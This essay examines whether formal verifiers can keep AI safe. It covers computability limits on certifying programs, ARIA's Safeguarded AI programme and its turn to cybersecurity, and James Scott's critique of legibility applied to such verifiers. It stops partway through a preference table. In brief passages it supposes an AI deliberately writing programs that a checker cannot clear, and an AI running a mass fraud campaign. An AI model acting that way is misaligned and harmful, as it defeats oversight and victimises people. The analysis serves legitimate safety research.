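Dickson's objections concern how little people know about the world. Two papers from November 2026 prove that a gatekeeper would still face limits even if it had an exact definition of the forbidden actions and could read all the code it was judging.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that decides from the code alone whether a program may run. The paper proves that no gatekeeper can approve exactly the safe programs if programs can express any computation and may run for ever, the rules concern visible behaviour, and every verdict needs evidence a machine can check in finite time. One program in the paper searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. It is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an open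 question at the time. More generally, a program can run any computation and misbehave when it finishes. A method that certified exactly the safe programs would identify every computation that never finishes, which Turing's work on the halting problem showed to be impossible.

Evidence can establish any violation of a rule such as "never open the safe", but not every case of compliance, because a program that has behaved well so far may misbehave at the next step. Other rules, such as never revealing a secret or eventually answering every request, have both violations and cases of compliance that no finite evidence can establish. According to a further theorem, the rules for which evidence can always confirm compliance are those that a finite record of events can settle, such as a rule that the program publish a signed statement before it acts.

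With a time limit, the gatekeeper can answer the question by running the program in isolation until the time is up. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program, assuming that programs can refer to their own code and simulate one another efficiently. The proof constructs a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted, so a checker that finishes early is wrong about that program.

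In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson study AI agents that write and run computer programs. They count a program as dangerous if it behaves like some known or unknown dangerous program. Infinitely many programs meet this definition, so no finite blacklist catches them all. Any certification method that never certifies an unsafe agent also fails to certify some safe agent that only ever makes harmless requests. A list of approved tools doesn't help if it includes an interpreter, because the agent can give the interpreter a dangerous program as data. A list of permitted DNA sequences has the same weakness if buyers can assemble them into something not on the list.

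Because real computers have finite memory and time, an algorithm can decide whether an agent is safe, provided that the test for danger always gives an answer. But this can take an enormous amount of computation. Suppose an agent remembers the last L entries of its history and each entry has B + 1 possible values. Franco and Gershenson prove that a verifier that can only observe the agent's choices may have to examine (B + 1)^L + L − 1 situations. With 10 possible values and 20 entries, that is more than 10²⁰. Even if the verifier can read the agent's code, the problem is in general PSPACE-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory.

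These theorems apply to checkers that must be right about every program, but a gatekeeper can refuse any program it cannot clear. Pérez-Acle states the exact condition for this to work. Let P be the set of safe programs and O the set of programs the gatekeeper must allow. The gatekeeper can meet its obligations and always give an answer if an algorithm can decide membership in some set A with O ⊆ A ⊆ P. Linux already has such a gatekeeper, the eBPF verifier, which admits additions to the core of the operating system only if it can prove them safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. Another method, proof-carrying code, requires a program's supplier to provide the proof. Omohundro makes the same point about the halting problem, that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software if they can design software to be verifiable.

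Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Watching each program for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, while watching for 128 steps missed none. Hard cases are rare among random programs, but an AI trying to defeat the gatekeeper could write them deliberately. A gatekeeper that requires proof would reject them, and an honest AI could usually write a simpler program for the same job.

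### Engineered and open domains

Ammann's more general reply to people who distrust world models is that any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong. Testing relies on new situations resembling those already tried, and threat modelling relies on a complete enough list of threats. She doesn't think it is clear that gatekeepers need more of these beliefs, or more doubtful ones. A written world model at least lets people find the assumptions and check them. Fonseca and colleagues did something like this when they built a toolkit to test the places where proved code interacts with everything else. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs in their study.

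This is a good answer to anyone who rejects gatekeepers merely because their guarantees are conditional. It helps less when nobody can check the condition. Someone compiling a list of permitted DNA pieces could publish the assumption that no combination of them is dangerous, but that would not make the assumption easier to test.

Some physical systems, such as the home battery, are fairly easy to guarantee, and software can be harder, although Dickson presents the difficulty as one about physical systems. A programmer may be able to prove that a program resists every attack on itself, but not that it will never trigger an unknown bug in a stranger's database, because that proof would need a model of every machine the program might reach. Economic activities also vary in how hard they are to guarantee. A bank could prove that its software never lets an account go below zero, but not that its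 lending will never contribute to a recession.

The battery and the bank account are predictable because people designed them so that only a few measurable things matter. Whether a domain is engineered or open is therefore more important than whether it is physical or social. Many activities have both engineered and open parts. Engineers designed the Mars lander but not the Martian atmosphere, and a DNA machine is an engineered device whose products go to hospitals, farms and other people's laboratories. A guarantee can cover the engineered part, and it can extend further only if someone can put reliable bounds on how the open part will behave.

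People can also move this boundary without learning anything new about the world. A warehouse owner who can't model how visitors will walk among the robots can keep the visitors out with a fence and a locked gate, so the model no longer has to include them.

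## The view that AI will extend formal models to social and economic life

Some supporters of gatekeepers expect guarantees to cover more of social and economic life, because AI will write models that people could never write by hand. Dalrymple, who posts online as davidad, proposed such an approach in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), an early draft of what became the ARIA programme. People and AI systems would build a formal model of the world together, and representatives of different groups would agree on which outcomes to rule out. A powerful AI would then search for a plan, and a verifier would check it against the model before anyone carried it out. The aim was to get humanity through the "acute risk period", when advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

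### The scientific sufficiency hypothesis

The plan relies on what Dalrymple calls the scientific sufficiency hypothesis. He supposes that developers can train a world model that covers "enough critical dynamics accurately enough" to end the dangerous period, and that this model can be "fully understood by a collection of humans". He means that people would understand it as they understand existing science, where nobody knows everything but experts know each part.

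This does not require a complete model of the world. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), which Dalrymple proofread, Kolly and Segerie give Dalrymple's example of a person who knows nothing about music but can be confident that their hearing is safe as long as the sound stays below 80 decibels. They also think the model could leave out particle physics, because a verified AI would be too cautious to interfere with particle experiments. But they are unsure how much of the biosphere and human civilisation the model would have to include.

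Dalrymple once shared the view that no formal model can prove anything about the real world. He now thinks good enough models are plausible, and expects that building them will mostly mean consolidating science people already understand. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), he proposes that human-level AI do much of the work of formalising scientific models, "from quantum chemistry to atmospheric dynamics". He argues that physical phenomena will probably stay the same even if AI changes the world dramatically, and that scientific explanations are compact enough for people to understand.

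Neither reason applies easily to economic life. Unlike molecules, workers and employers will behave differently after AI transforms the labour market, and economists have no theory of them as compact and reliable as the laws of chemistry. The original case for scientific sufficiency is therefore mainly about natural science. In 2024, Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors went further and proposed using machine learning to produce the models of human users and the world economy that engineers cannot write.

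Dalrymple adds that if the hypothesis is false, people will find out before deployment, so the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". Finding out in time is likely if the developers fail to produce a model or the verifier fails to find a proof. It is less likely if the developers produce a plausible model with an important mistake, because the verifier could then approve a dangerous plan.

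### How AI would help to write the models

Dalrymple imagined AI services called modellers that would propose pieces of the world model, leaving people with something like "code review and natural-language feedback". Kolly and Segerie describe AI extracting knowledge from two million scientific papers, only a handful of which contain crucial information, and people checking the resulting model line by line.

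Suppose a hospital wants an AI to manage its emergency department. A modeller reads research on queues and the hospital's own records, then writes a *probabilistic program*, a program that includes random events. Each run simulates one possible night. On a busy evening, 14 patients arrive per hour and the staff can treat 10, so the program predicts about 40 people will be waiting after ten hours.

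Another AI looks for mistakes. Dalrymple wanted some of the modellers to search for events that the current model allows but that would greatly surprise people. The AI might show a nurse the predicted night with 40 people in the waiting room. The nurse replies that this never happens, because many of them would have gone home. The modeller adds a rule that waiting patients leave at a rate of 10% an hour, and the prediction falls to about 25.

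The correction improves the forecast but exposes a problem with the safety specification. If the specification limits only the number of people waiting, the department looks safer when a seriously ill patient gives up and goes home.

The AI needs practice at turning English descriptions into formal models, but few examples exist. Kolly and Segerie suggest starting with existing models in PRISM, a language for probabilistic models that software can verify. A language model would describe each of them in English, and developers would then train it to translate the descriptions back into PRISM. Dalrymple and colleagues think that programs written this way may be readable by default if the AI learned from code written by people. They expect predictive accuracy to be the main difficulty.

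They also describe a way for AI to learn models directly from data. Given data D, it would assign each theory T a probability P(T | D) proportional to P(D | T) × P(T). A theory gets more weight the more plausible it was beforehand and the more likely it made the data. Suppose the hospital has two theories about why patients leave. In theory A they leave at a constant rate, and in theory B they leave in large numbers once the room looks crowded. If the theories start out equally plausible and the records are 20 times as likely under A, A has a probability of 20/21, or about 95%.

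Suppose a staff rota has a 0.1% chance of violating the specification under A and a 10% chance under B. The weighted average is about 0.6%, so a gatekeeper that requires a risk below 1% would approve the rota. Dalrymple prefers a more cautious method called *infra-Bayesianism*, in which the model is a set of probability distributions and a plan must be acceptable under all of them. If the set includes both theories, the gatekeeper rejects the rota because its risk under B is 10%.

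Calculating P(T | D) exactly is usually infeasible, but Dalrymple and colleagues describe approximations that approach the right answer with more computation. The method therefore becomes more promising as computers improve, but it compares only theories that the system can express. If patients start leaving because a private clinic has opened across the road, and none of those theories includes other clinics, more computation will not identify the cause.

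AI is getting much better at the programming part of this work. In the revised ARIA thesis, Ammann writes that Claude Opus 4.6 reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a task estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. However, an AI that reimplements a toolkit can check its results against the original's, while an AI that models the hospital's patients has only records of past nights to check against.

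### Does dangerous AI imply that accurate models are possible?

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI can become powerful enough to seriously endanger humanity, it is reasonable to assume that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. They point out that many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans. The argument needs the further premise that nobody can do this without predicting the results of their actions. If the AI can make these predictions, the relevant parts of the world must be predictable.

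This is a good reply to anyone who believes both that AI could outwit humanity and that the world is too chaotic to model. It provides much less support for a gatekeeper that governs economic life, because an attacker can choose a plan that avoids whatever is hard to predict. Suppose an AI sends a fraudulent message to a million people, each of whom has a one in a thousand chance of believing it. If they decide independently, the expected number of victims is 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 32. The AI can count on at least 900 victims without knowing who they will be. A gatekeeper that had to protect all million people would need to know much more about them.

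An AI can also carry out a long plan reliably by correcting it along the way. A driver can cross an unfamiliar city without a model that predicts the traffic, by responding to what happens. A gatekeeper with a backup controller can do something similar when mistakes are reversible. But many economic mistakes are hard to reverse; for example, a firm that went bankrupt when interest rates rose does not reopen when they fall.

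Finally, the argument applies only to AI that is dangerous because it is good at predicting. An AI that sets rents for half a city could cause thousands of evictions because it is bad at predicting what tenants can pay. Those evictions would not be evidence that an accurate model of tenants is possible.

### Can people audit a model that is good enough for planning?

Even if an AI has an accurate model of the economy, that model may consist of billions of parameters that nobody can interpret. Dalrymple's answer distinguishes a world model from a policy. A child can learn the rules of Go, but the best Go programs play in ways nobody fully understands. He hopes that science resembles the rules, so that people could audit the scientific principles and a verifier could check the plan they cannot understand. Developers would discard anything an AI had learned about the world if people could not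 understand it. He considers this feasible for world models, but not for policies.

Making a model of human behaviour interpretable may discard the part that made its predictions accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues say it is "dubious" that anyone can create a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would itself be an AGI. For example, a program that could predict everything an engineer would write could also do the engineer's written work. They conclude that accuracy and interpretability may sometimes fundamentally trade off against each other.

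Dalrymple had another reason not to model people in detail. When a commenter on his 2023 list asked how the plan would prevent AI from manipulating people with propaganda, Dalrymple replied that the world model should be largely agnostic about human behaviour. If someone built a detailed model of how human nervous systems respond to language, he thought the AI's policy would probably include trying to persuade people, and he classed this as misuse. So although he expected AI to formalise a great deal of science, he never planned to have it predict society in detail. He wanted the model to allow for a wide range of things people might do, which raises the separate question of whether such a model can still support any useful guarantee.

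The amount of reading would be large but manageable. Dalrymple compares the task with code review at Google, where he says at least three people have reviewed each of several billion lines. Suppose a model of a national health service has 10 million lines and a reviewer can check 200 an hour. Having three people review every line would take 150,000 hours, or about a year's work for 90 people.

But a reviewer can't tell whether a model's rules are true just by reading them. Though the rule that waiting patients leave at 10% an hour is clear, nothing in the program shows whether it is true on a crowded night in January. Economists who review a model of bank runs might also wait twenty years to see whether it was right, whereas Google's engineers find out about many of their mistakes quickly because people use the software all the time.

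Reviewers must also understand the language of the model. According to Kolly and Segerie, Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop infra-Bayesianism, said that only three people in the world fully understood her series of posts on it. To spare reviewers most of the mathematics, Ammann proposes tools that let them move between text and diagrams, and that show them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. A nurse could then correct the hospital model without knowing how the verifier works. Ammann thinks this becomes more important as AI takes over the search for proofs, because trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions.

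A model can also be good enough for planning but too detailed for proof. A planner can run the hospital program a thousand times and choose the rota that does best, but a verifier has to account for every possible run. Forty waiting patients, each at one of five levels of urgency, can be in 5⁴⁰ possible combinations, or about 9 × 10²⁷. If the verifier treats patients at the same level as interchangeable, only the number at each level matters, which leaves 135,751 combinations. This makes the proof much easier, but the model no longer distinguishes an urgent patient who has just arrived from one who has been waiting since noon.

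Dalrymple accepts that tighter bounds take more computing time. If the bounds are too loose, the verifier doesn't approve the plan. He doubts that existing verification methods will scale well and hopes that powerful AI will help find the proofs. He wanted to work first on the part he considers hardest, a mathematical framework for combining models of different kinds and levels of detail.

The plan had little experimental support in its early years. Kolly and Segerie proposed testing it on a simple video game before applying it to electricity grids. About two years later, one of them wrote that this had not happened and that the complete lack of prototypes was their main concern. Dalrymple had expected the world model to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. Another reviewer thought it very implausible that a good enough simulation would be so easy to build.

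### The wider scope of ARIA's revised thesis

In the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann made it an explicit aim to bring more real-world phenomena under "precise, checkable formal representation". She defines *scope* as the kinds of systems that people can formally model and verify. Widening it could mean, for instance, moving from software alone to systems that also depend on hardware, physical processes and chance. *Scale* is a separate measure of how close the verified products are to real use.

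To widen the scope, ARIA funds 22 projects in mathematical theory meant to produce a common language for world models, specifications and proofs. Ammann compares the most ambitious version of this language to the relational model of data, which Edgar Codd proposed in 1970 and which became the basis for much of the world's database software.

Ammann's examples of possible applications include macroeconomic modelling, healthcare triage and R&D planning. The uses she proposes are more modest than extending gatekeepers to social and economic life. She places macroeconomic modelling under scientific modelling, where she says that "the goal is not certified autonomy". AI would help economists make their models more formal and easier to audit, and the verifier might check a model for consistency instead of correctness. She does not propose a gatekeeper that would let an AI set interest rates. Healthcare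 triage comes under decision support and optimisation, where a tool might recommend which patients to treat first, with guarantees relative to its model.

Triage and R&D planning had also appeared in ARIA's August 2024 call for applications, along with personalised educational curricula, which are missing from the 2026 list. The inclusion of triage and R&D planning in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that advances in AI have made social life easier to model.

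### What ARIA funded

The programme's spending shows more clearly what ARIA has tried to do.

| Date | Decision | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | ARIA invites teams to prepare applications in domains such as energy, transport and healthcare | £5.4 million, with about £8 million planned for a second phase |
| April 2025 | Nine application teams are at work on the first phase | From the £5.4 million |
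| November 2025 | ARIA stops the second phase of its machine-learning work | £18 million, which it moves to tools for modelling and proof |
| Early 2026 | ARIA drops the second phase of the applications | The planned £8 million or so |
| May 2026 | ARIA invites proposals in cybersecurity | £20 million |
| By November 2026 | ARIA is backing eight cybersecurity projects | £22 million |

Most of the first-phase projects that ARIA and the teams have described publicly concern physical systems or logistics. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), one of its teams was developing safety specifications and test problems for AI that coordinates electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries. Mind Foundry, a British AI company, worked with the engineering firm WSP on maintaining ageing structures such as bridges.

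Two projects came closer to economic life. Another Oxford team, led by Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, aimed to give quantitative guarantees for AI that manages business processes, using probabilistic models and the PRISM software. A start-up called HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. Optimists expect AI to make this kind of work much cheaper.

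These projects did little to test that expectation. In the first phase, ARIA asked the teams to write their models by hand or find existing ones. In the second phase, the teams were supposed to write larger models with ARIA's AI tools, but ARIA cancelled that phase. It let the existing projects finish and considered extending a few of them.

### Why ARIA turned to cybersecurity

ARIA explained each change. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected at that point. The £18 million would have paid a single non-profit to develop the machine-learning capabilities that gatekeepers need. He now expected general-purpose AI to acquire many of those capabilities soon anyway, and thought he would probably have selected no team.

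Fast progress also undermined the purpose of the applications. ARIA had wanted to show developers a much safer way to deploy powerful AI than offering it to everyone as a general-purpose chat service. This would have been most useful if developers were willing to keep high-risk AI from the public, but ARIA says on its programme website that recent progress has falsified the hypothesis that they might be. Ammann adds in the revised thesis that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient to powerful AI, whether or not anyone uses gatekeepers.

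ARIA considers cybersecurity the most urgent place to start. In its May 2026 call for proposals, it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Ammann argues in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) that fixing such bugs one at a time leaves defenders in an endless race, whereas a proof can rule out a whole class of them. Dalrymple also wanted to have an effect sooner and noted that feedback comes much faster in information technology.

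The 2024 call is good evidence that this change was not an admission that only software can be modelled well enough. In that call, ARIA described verified software as "highly suitable" for a simplified gatekeeper, but left it out because AI researchers already believed that it was possible and valuable. Software was therefore at least as suitable for modelling when ARIA rejected it as when ARIA chose it two years later. In those two years, the speed of AI progress, the threat from hackers and the prospects for international agreement had changed.

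ARIA also dropped the planned second phase for electricity grids, which engineers know how to model. If it had chosen domains mainly by how well people can model them, the grid projects would have been among the last it dropped. Ammann still intends to move into energy, transport and supply chains as the tools improve.

Modelability played some part in the decision. ARIA argues in the 2026 call that defenders can win in "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist only of sending data to a computer, because the ways in are "bounded and, in principle, fully characterisable". The same claim would be hard to make about fraud or unemployment. Fast feedback is also partly a matter of modelability, because a team can correct wrong assumptions sooner if it discovers them within days.

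The definition of pure cyber excludes several kinds of attack, including those that deceive people and those that exploit badly configured systems. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. The European Commission estimated the total cost for 2020 at £5 trillion, so pure cyber would account for £1.5–2 trillion. The other £3–3.5 trillion would come from attacks that perfectly verified software might not stop, such as a phone call that persuades an employee to reveal a password.

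ARIA's change of course is therefore weak evidence about the limits of formal modelling. Its teams neither tried and failed to build a gatekeeper for an economy nor showed that AI can write a trustworthy model of one. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and Ammann has left open whether it will invite another round of applications before then.

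## The worry that society will be reshaped to fit the models

If people cannot model some part of social life as it is, they can simplify it until a model fits. A warehouse owner who does this by fencing out visitors causes little harm, but a government that does it to farming villages can cause hunger. *Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist and anthropologist James C. Scott, is the best-known account of how such simplification goes wrong. Scott, who studied peasant life in Southeast Asia, wanted to know why so many schemes to improve people's lives ended badly.

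### Legibility and practical knowledge

Scott calls a society *legible* if officials can read and manage it from a distance. Early states knew very little about the people they ruled. The size of a bushel varied from place to place, and until at least the fourteenth century most Europeans had no permanent surname. A tax collector needed local people to tell him who owed what, and they had good reasons to mislead him.

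Scott later summarised his argument in *About this Issue*, for the libertarian online magazine Cato Unbound. He describes how Florence tried in 1427 to record the names, wealth and land of everyone in its territory. A third of households in the city gave a second name, but only a tenth did in the countryside. The project failed largely because people were slow to cooperate.

Over several centuries, states imposed surnames, standard measures, land registers and censuses. Each helps outsiders by replacing something that local people already have. Scott's example is a road in Connecticut between the towns of Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, so the name tells them where it goes. But four other towns nearby also have a Durham Road, so an ambulance dispatcher would not know which one a caller meant. The state's name,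 Route 77, identifies the road unambiguously.

Measuring something can also change it. From the 1790s until 1917, France taxed houses by their doors and windows, because an assessor could count them from outside. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, and Scott says the effects on rural health lasted more than a century.

Officials tend to miss what Scott calls *metis*, a Greek word he uses for practical skill that is gained by experience and hard to write down as rules. A harbour pilot, for example, takes over from a ship's captain near port because he knows the local currents and sandbanks. Scott also mentions work-to-rule strikes, in which workers nearly halt a factory by following every regulation exactly. The factory normally runs because they know when to depart from the rules.

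### How foresters remade the forest

Scott's main example is forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. The princes wanted a steady income from their forests, so their officials described each forest by the timber and firewood they could sell every year. They left out the leaves that villagers fed to animals, the bark they used for tanning, the nuts and fruit they ate, and nearly every plant and animal that earned the crown nothing.

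Foresters estimated the timber by sorting trees into five size classes. Scott describes assistants who walked through a sample plot and hammered a nail into each tree, using a different colour for each class. They knew how many nails they had started with, so they counted the trees in each class by subtracting the nails left over. Foresters estimated the volume of wood by treating a trunk as a cone. A tree 25 metres tall and 40 centimetres across at the base would contain ⅓ × π × 0.2² × 25, or about 1.05 cubic metres. They then calculated the stock of the whole forest from the sample, and used assumptions about growth to decide how much to cut each year.

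After describing the forest, the foresters redesigned it to be easier to describe. They replaced mixed woodland with a single species, usually Norway spruce or Scots pine, planted trees of the same age in straight rows, and cleared the undergrowth. Crews could follow a few simple rules, and merchants could buy trunks of nearly equal size. For almost a century yields were steady and costs were low, and the method became a standard for foresters around the world.

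The trouble became obvious only with later plantings, because spruce takes about eighty years to mature. The first trees had grown in soil that the old forest had enriched. Later trees grew more slowly because the new forest lacked the fallen wood and the variety of plants, insects and birds that build up soil. Pests and storms also did more damage, since trees of one species and one age tend to have the same weaknesses. Scott cites the German forester Richard Plochmann, who put the loss at 20 to 30% of production after two or three generations of pure spruce. Foresters then had to pay for fertiliser and insecticide, and tried to bring back the animals that had disappeared.

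Plochmann's figure compares later spruce plantations with earlier ones, so it does not show that the old mixed forest would have produced more timber. Much of that forest was already in poor condition after centuries of grazing and felling. Scott also links the plantations to the word *Waldsterben*, or forest death. But the word became famous in the 1980s because of acid rain, and fears of a catastrophe turned out to be greatly exaggerated.

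More recent damage gives Scott some support. Organikos' *The New Forestry In Germany* (2022) reproduces a report by the journalist Gabriel Popkin about a couple who own nearly 500 hectares of forest in eastern Germany. They had planned to sell its neat rows of spruce, but by summer 2021 brambles covered a hillside that had been green four years earlier. Popkin attributes the dieback to climate change, so it fits Scott's claim that uniform forests cope badly with shocks, but it is little evidence of whether they exhaust the soil.

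### How Tanzania moved five million people

Between 1973 and 1976, the Tanzanian government moved at least five million people into planned villages. The president, Julius Nyerere, wanted them to have schools, clinics and clean water, which are hard to provide to scattered homesteads. He had first asked people to move, but when too few did, the government made moving compulsory. Officials burned some old houses so that families could not go back.

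Officials often placed the new houses in rows along a main road, where they were easy to reach and count. They told villagers what to grow and preferred fields of a single crop to the mixed planting that many farmers practised. According to Scott, about 60% of the new villages were on semi-arid land unsuitable for permanent cultivation, so farmers had to walk a long way to usable fields. Their knowledge of the soil and rainfall at their old homes was much less useful at the new ones.

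Tanzania had to import huge amounts of food from 1973 to 1975. A drought struck in the same period, so the imports cannot all be blamed on villagisation. Scott considers this one of the milder cases, because Nyerere disliked violence and many farmers found ways to evade the plan. Soviet collectivisation of farms, which he also describes, led to millions of deaths.

Scott argues that the worst disasters combine four conditions. The first is *administrative ordering*, which means simplifying nature and society so that officials can manage them. The second is *high-modernist ideology*, an overconfident belief that experts can redesign society scientifically. The third is an authoritarian state willing and able to force the design on people, and the fourth is a civil society too weak to resist. Administrative ordering is common, since every modern state has a land register, and it is often harmless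 by itself.

### Objections to Scott

Scott agrees that legibility also saves lives and secures rights. In his book, he praises the network of United States hospitals that reports to the Centers for Disease Control for helping epidemiologists discover AIDS and Legionnaires' disease. Answering his critics in Cato Unbound (2010), he describes France's replacement of the medieval estates with citizens who had equal rights as a great emancipation. He adds that this also made it possible to conscript them for Napoleon's wars.

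Scott's general answer is that legibility is morally neutral, and that whether it helps or harms depends on what people use it for. In 1941, officials in Amsterdam made a map on which each dot represented ten Jewish residents. The map helped the Nazis deport them, but Scott notes in his book that officials could have used the same information to feed them. He also doesn't defend all local practices, since many are oppressive.

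I think purpose matters less than this answer implies, 

because nobody intended the French tax on doors and windows to make peasants ill.

Economists have objected that Scott is unfair to markets. DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, admires Scott's book and places it in a long tradition of economists who opposed central planning. The best known is Friedrich Hayek, who argued that planners cannot gather the knowledge dispersed among individuals. Farrell (2007), in *DeLong, Scott and Hayek*, summarises the complaint this way: Scott is a follower of Hayek who will not admit it, and so he wrongly concludes that markets harm freedom. Farrell, a political scientist, thinks Scott has good reasons for disagreeing with Hayek but should have developed them further.

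One of those reasons is that markets also standardise things. *Scott versus Hayek* (Farrell, 2010) quotes Scott on the Chicago grain trade, where merchants sorted a great variety of maize, soya and wheat into two or three grades to store and ship it in bulk. Scott accepts that such standards can bring massive gains in wealth. In reply, the economist Donald Boudreaux stresses that the standards let far more people coordinate their plans. Cato Unbound adds that standardisation by states may have helped the Industrial Revolution.

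Scott cares most about how much coercion is used to reshape society, which is a matter of degree. At one extreme, Dutch colonists on Java decided that a loosely connected group of people were "Chinese" and gave them separate courts, schools and police. After about sixty years, the people had adopted the category as their identity. Language is near the other extreme, because speakers can ignore the rules that academies publish. Scott places many modern markets closer to the coercive end than their defenders do, since large firms can use their wealth to influence the rules.

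Historians have also questioned parts of his account. Vandergeest and Peluso, who studied professional forestry in Asia, found that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) did more to spread and standardise it than the colonial networks centred on Europe, although many colonial foresters joined the FAO. If they are right, a standard can spread widely through expert advice to independent governments.

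### How the worry applies to gatekeepers

Nobody appears to have applied Scott's argument to AI gatekeepers in print. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* comes fairly close by asking how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, meaning a model that covers everything people might do. But the commenter doubts that people can be modelled, and does not predict that anyone will make them easier to model.

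Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Barath Raghavan, a computer scientist, apply Scott's ideas to software in *Seeing Like a Data Structure*. They argue that programmers now simplify the world much as officials did, but faster and in more places, and that people adapt to the result. Some restaurants call themselves "Thai Food Near Me" to show up in searches on mapping apps, and songwriters move the chorus towards the beginning to suit Spotify's algorithms. These anecdotes show that software can change behaviour, but not how often or how much harm it does. Schneier and Raghavan also call attempts to run society through rigid systems doomed, which is hard to reconcile with their view that having laws was a great improvement on having rulers.

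Combining their observations and Scott's with the definition of a gatekeeper gives an argument in four steps:

1. A guarantee covers only what the model covers.
2. If the model leaves out something people do, the guarantee may be false. If it allows for everything they might do, the guarantee may be useless.
3. Standardising what people do can be cheaper than modelling it.
4. Organisations that want guarantees will therefore rewrite their rules, records and know-how in a form that a verifier can check.

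Suppose an agency sends carers to elderly people's homes and wants an AI to plan the visits. The safety specification requires every visit to start on time. To check a plan against it, the verifier needs a model of how long visits last. At present the carers decide how long to stay, averaging 35 minutes but ranging from 15 to 75.

If the model assumes that every visit takes the average 35 minutes, the guarantee fails whenever a carer stays longer. Allowing 75 minutes keeps the guarantee valid, but each visit then needs an 85-minute slot, including ten minutes of travel. A carer can make only five such visits in an eight-hour day, instead of the ten that planning on the average would allow.

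The agency could pay researchers to find out why some visits take longer, perhaps because the client has had a fall or has spoken to nobody else that week. Or it could order carers to leave after 30 minutes. Each carer could then make twelve visits a day, and the proof would be easy. The records would probably change too. A carer who used to write that a client seemed low and had not eaten might just tick a box to show that the visit took place.

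Levy (2010), a political theorist, makes a similar point about Scott's planners. When they lack information, they reshape society to make it easier to know, and they often succeed in learning much of what they need to administer it. The agency would succeed in this sense too, because its visits really would start on time. It would also avoid paying for the research, while its clients would bear most of the burden of the shorter visits.

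The first two steps follow fairly directly from how gatekeepers work, if a cautious model of people really does give up too much. The other two are predictions about costs and incentives, and could be wrong. If AI becomes good at predicting which clients need longer visits, modelling may be cheaper than a 30-minute rule. But AI would also make it cheaper to check whether carers obey the rule.

The agency could also decide to do without a gatekeeper, but it would have much less choice if a regulator or insurer demanded a guarantee. The international consensus on gatekeepers that ARIA once hoped for is now less likely, as Ammann concedes, so such demands will probably come from particular industries first.

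Schneier and Raghavan point out that AI can now find patterns in raw data, so people no longer have to make the world legible by hand. A language model could plan visits from the carers' untidy notes, but a verifier needs exact definitions of a visit, a client and a late start. A gatekeeper would therefore need more of the explicit record-keeping that Scott describes than an ordinary AI system does.

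### Which of Scott's conditions would a gatekeeper supply?

| Condition | Tanzania in the 1970s | A gatekeeper for social or economic life |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative ordering | Officials planned villages and prescribed crops | Supplies it, because the model and specification need fixed categories |
| High-modernist ideology | Officials believed that scattered farms were backward | May encourage it, if people trust a proof more than its assumptions deserve |
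| Authoritarian state | The government forced people to move | Does not supply it, because a gatekeeper restrains an AI and has no power over people by itself |
| Weak civil society | Farmers had few organisations that could oppose the plan | Does not supply it, but could remove some informal ways of resisting |

The evidence on ideology is mixed. In the original thesis, Dalrymple described a gatekeeper as an AI whose job is to "fully understand the real-world interactions and consequences" of another AI's actions. This kind of ambition worried Scott. But the revised thesis calls for models that can express Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty to which nobody can assign probabilities. A designer who openly states the model's uncertainty does the opposite of what Scott's planners did. The overconfidence is more likely to come from a manager who hears that a system is "proven safe" and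 never asks about the assumptions behind the proof.

Informal resistance often makes bad plans bearable. Florentines avoided the census, and Tanzanian farmers evaded the planned villages. A sympathetic official can ignore an absurd rule, and a carer can stay an extra twenty minutes without reporting it. If an AI runs the service and a gatekeeper blocks every action that fails to meet the specification, there may be nobody left who can quietly make an exception.

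A gatekeeper in a democracy is therefore unlikely to cause a disaster like the ones in Scott's book, because courts, unions, newspapers and elections would still exist. Harm like that caused by the French tax is easier to imagine, with many people making small adjustments that slowly do damage. Coercion could also be strong in some places. A carer with only one possible employer nearby has little choice about the 30-minute rule, even though no government imposed it.

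### ARIA's answer

ARIA funds research on these problems, with six teams working to connect gatekeepers with social values, law and government. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads work on specifications that people write through public deliberation. Markus Brill at the University of Warwick studies how to combine different people's safety preferences, and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI works on AI that follows the law.

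Combining preferences is harder than it sounds. Suppose the agency asks three equally large groups to rank three specifications, which would guarantee punctual visits, long visits or low costs:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | Long visits | Punctual visits | Low costs |
| Families | Punctual visits | Low costs | Long visits |
| Taxpayers | Low costs | Long visits | Punctual visits |

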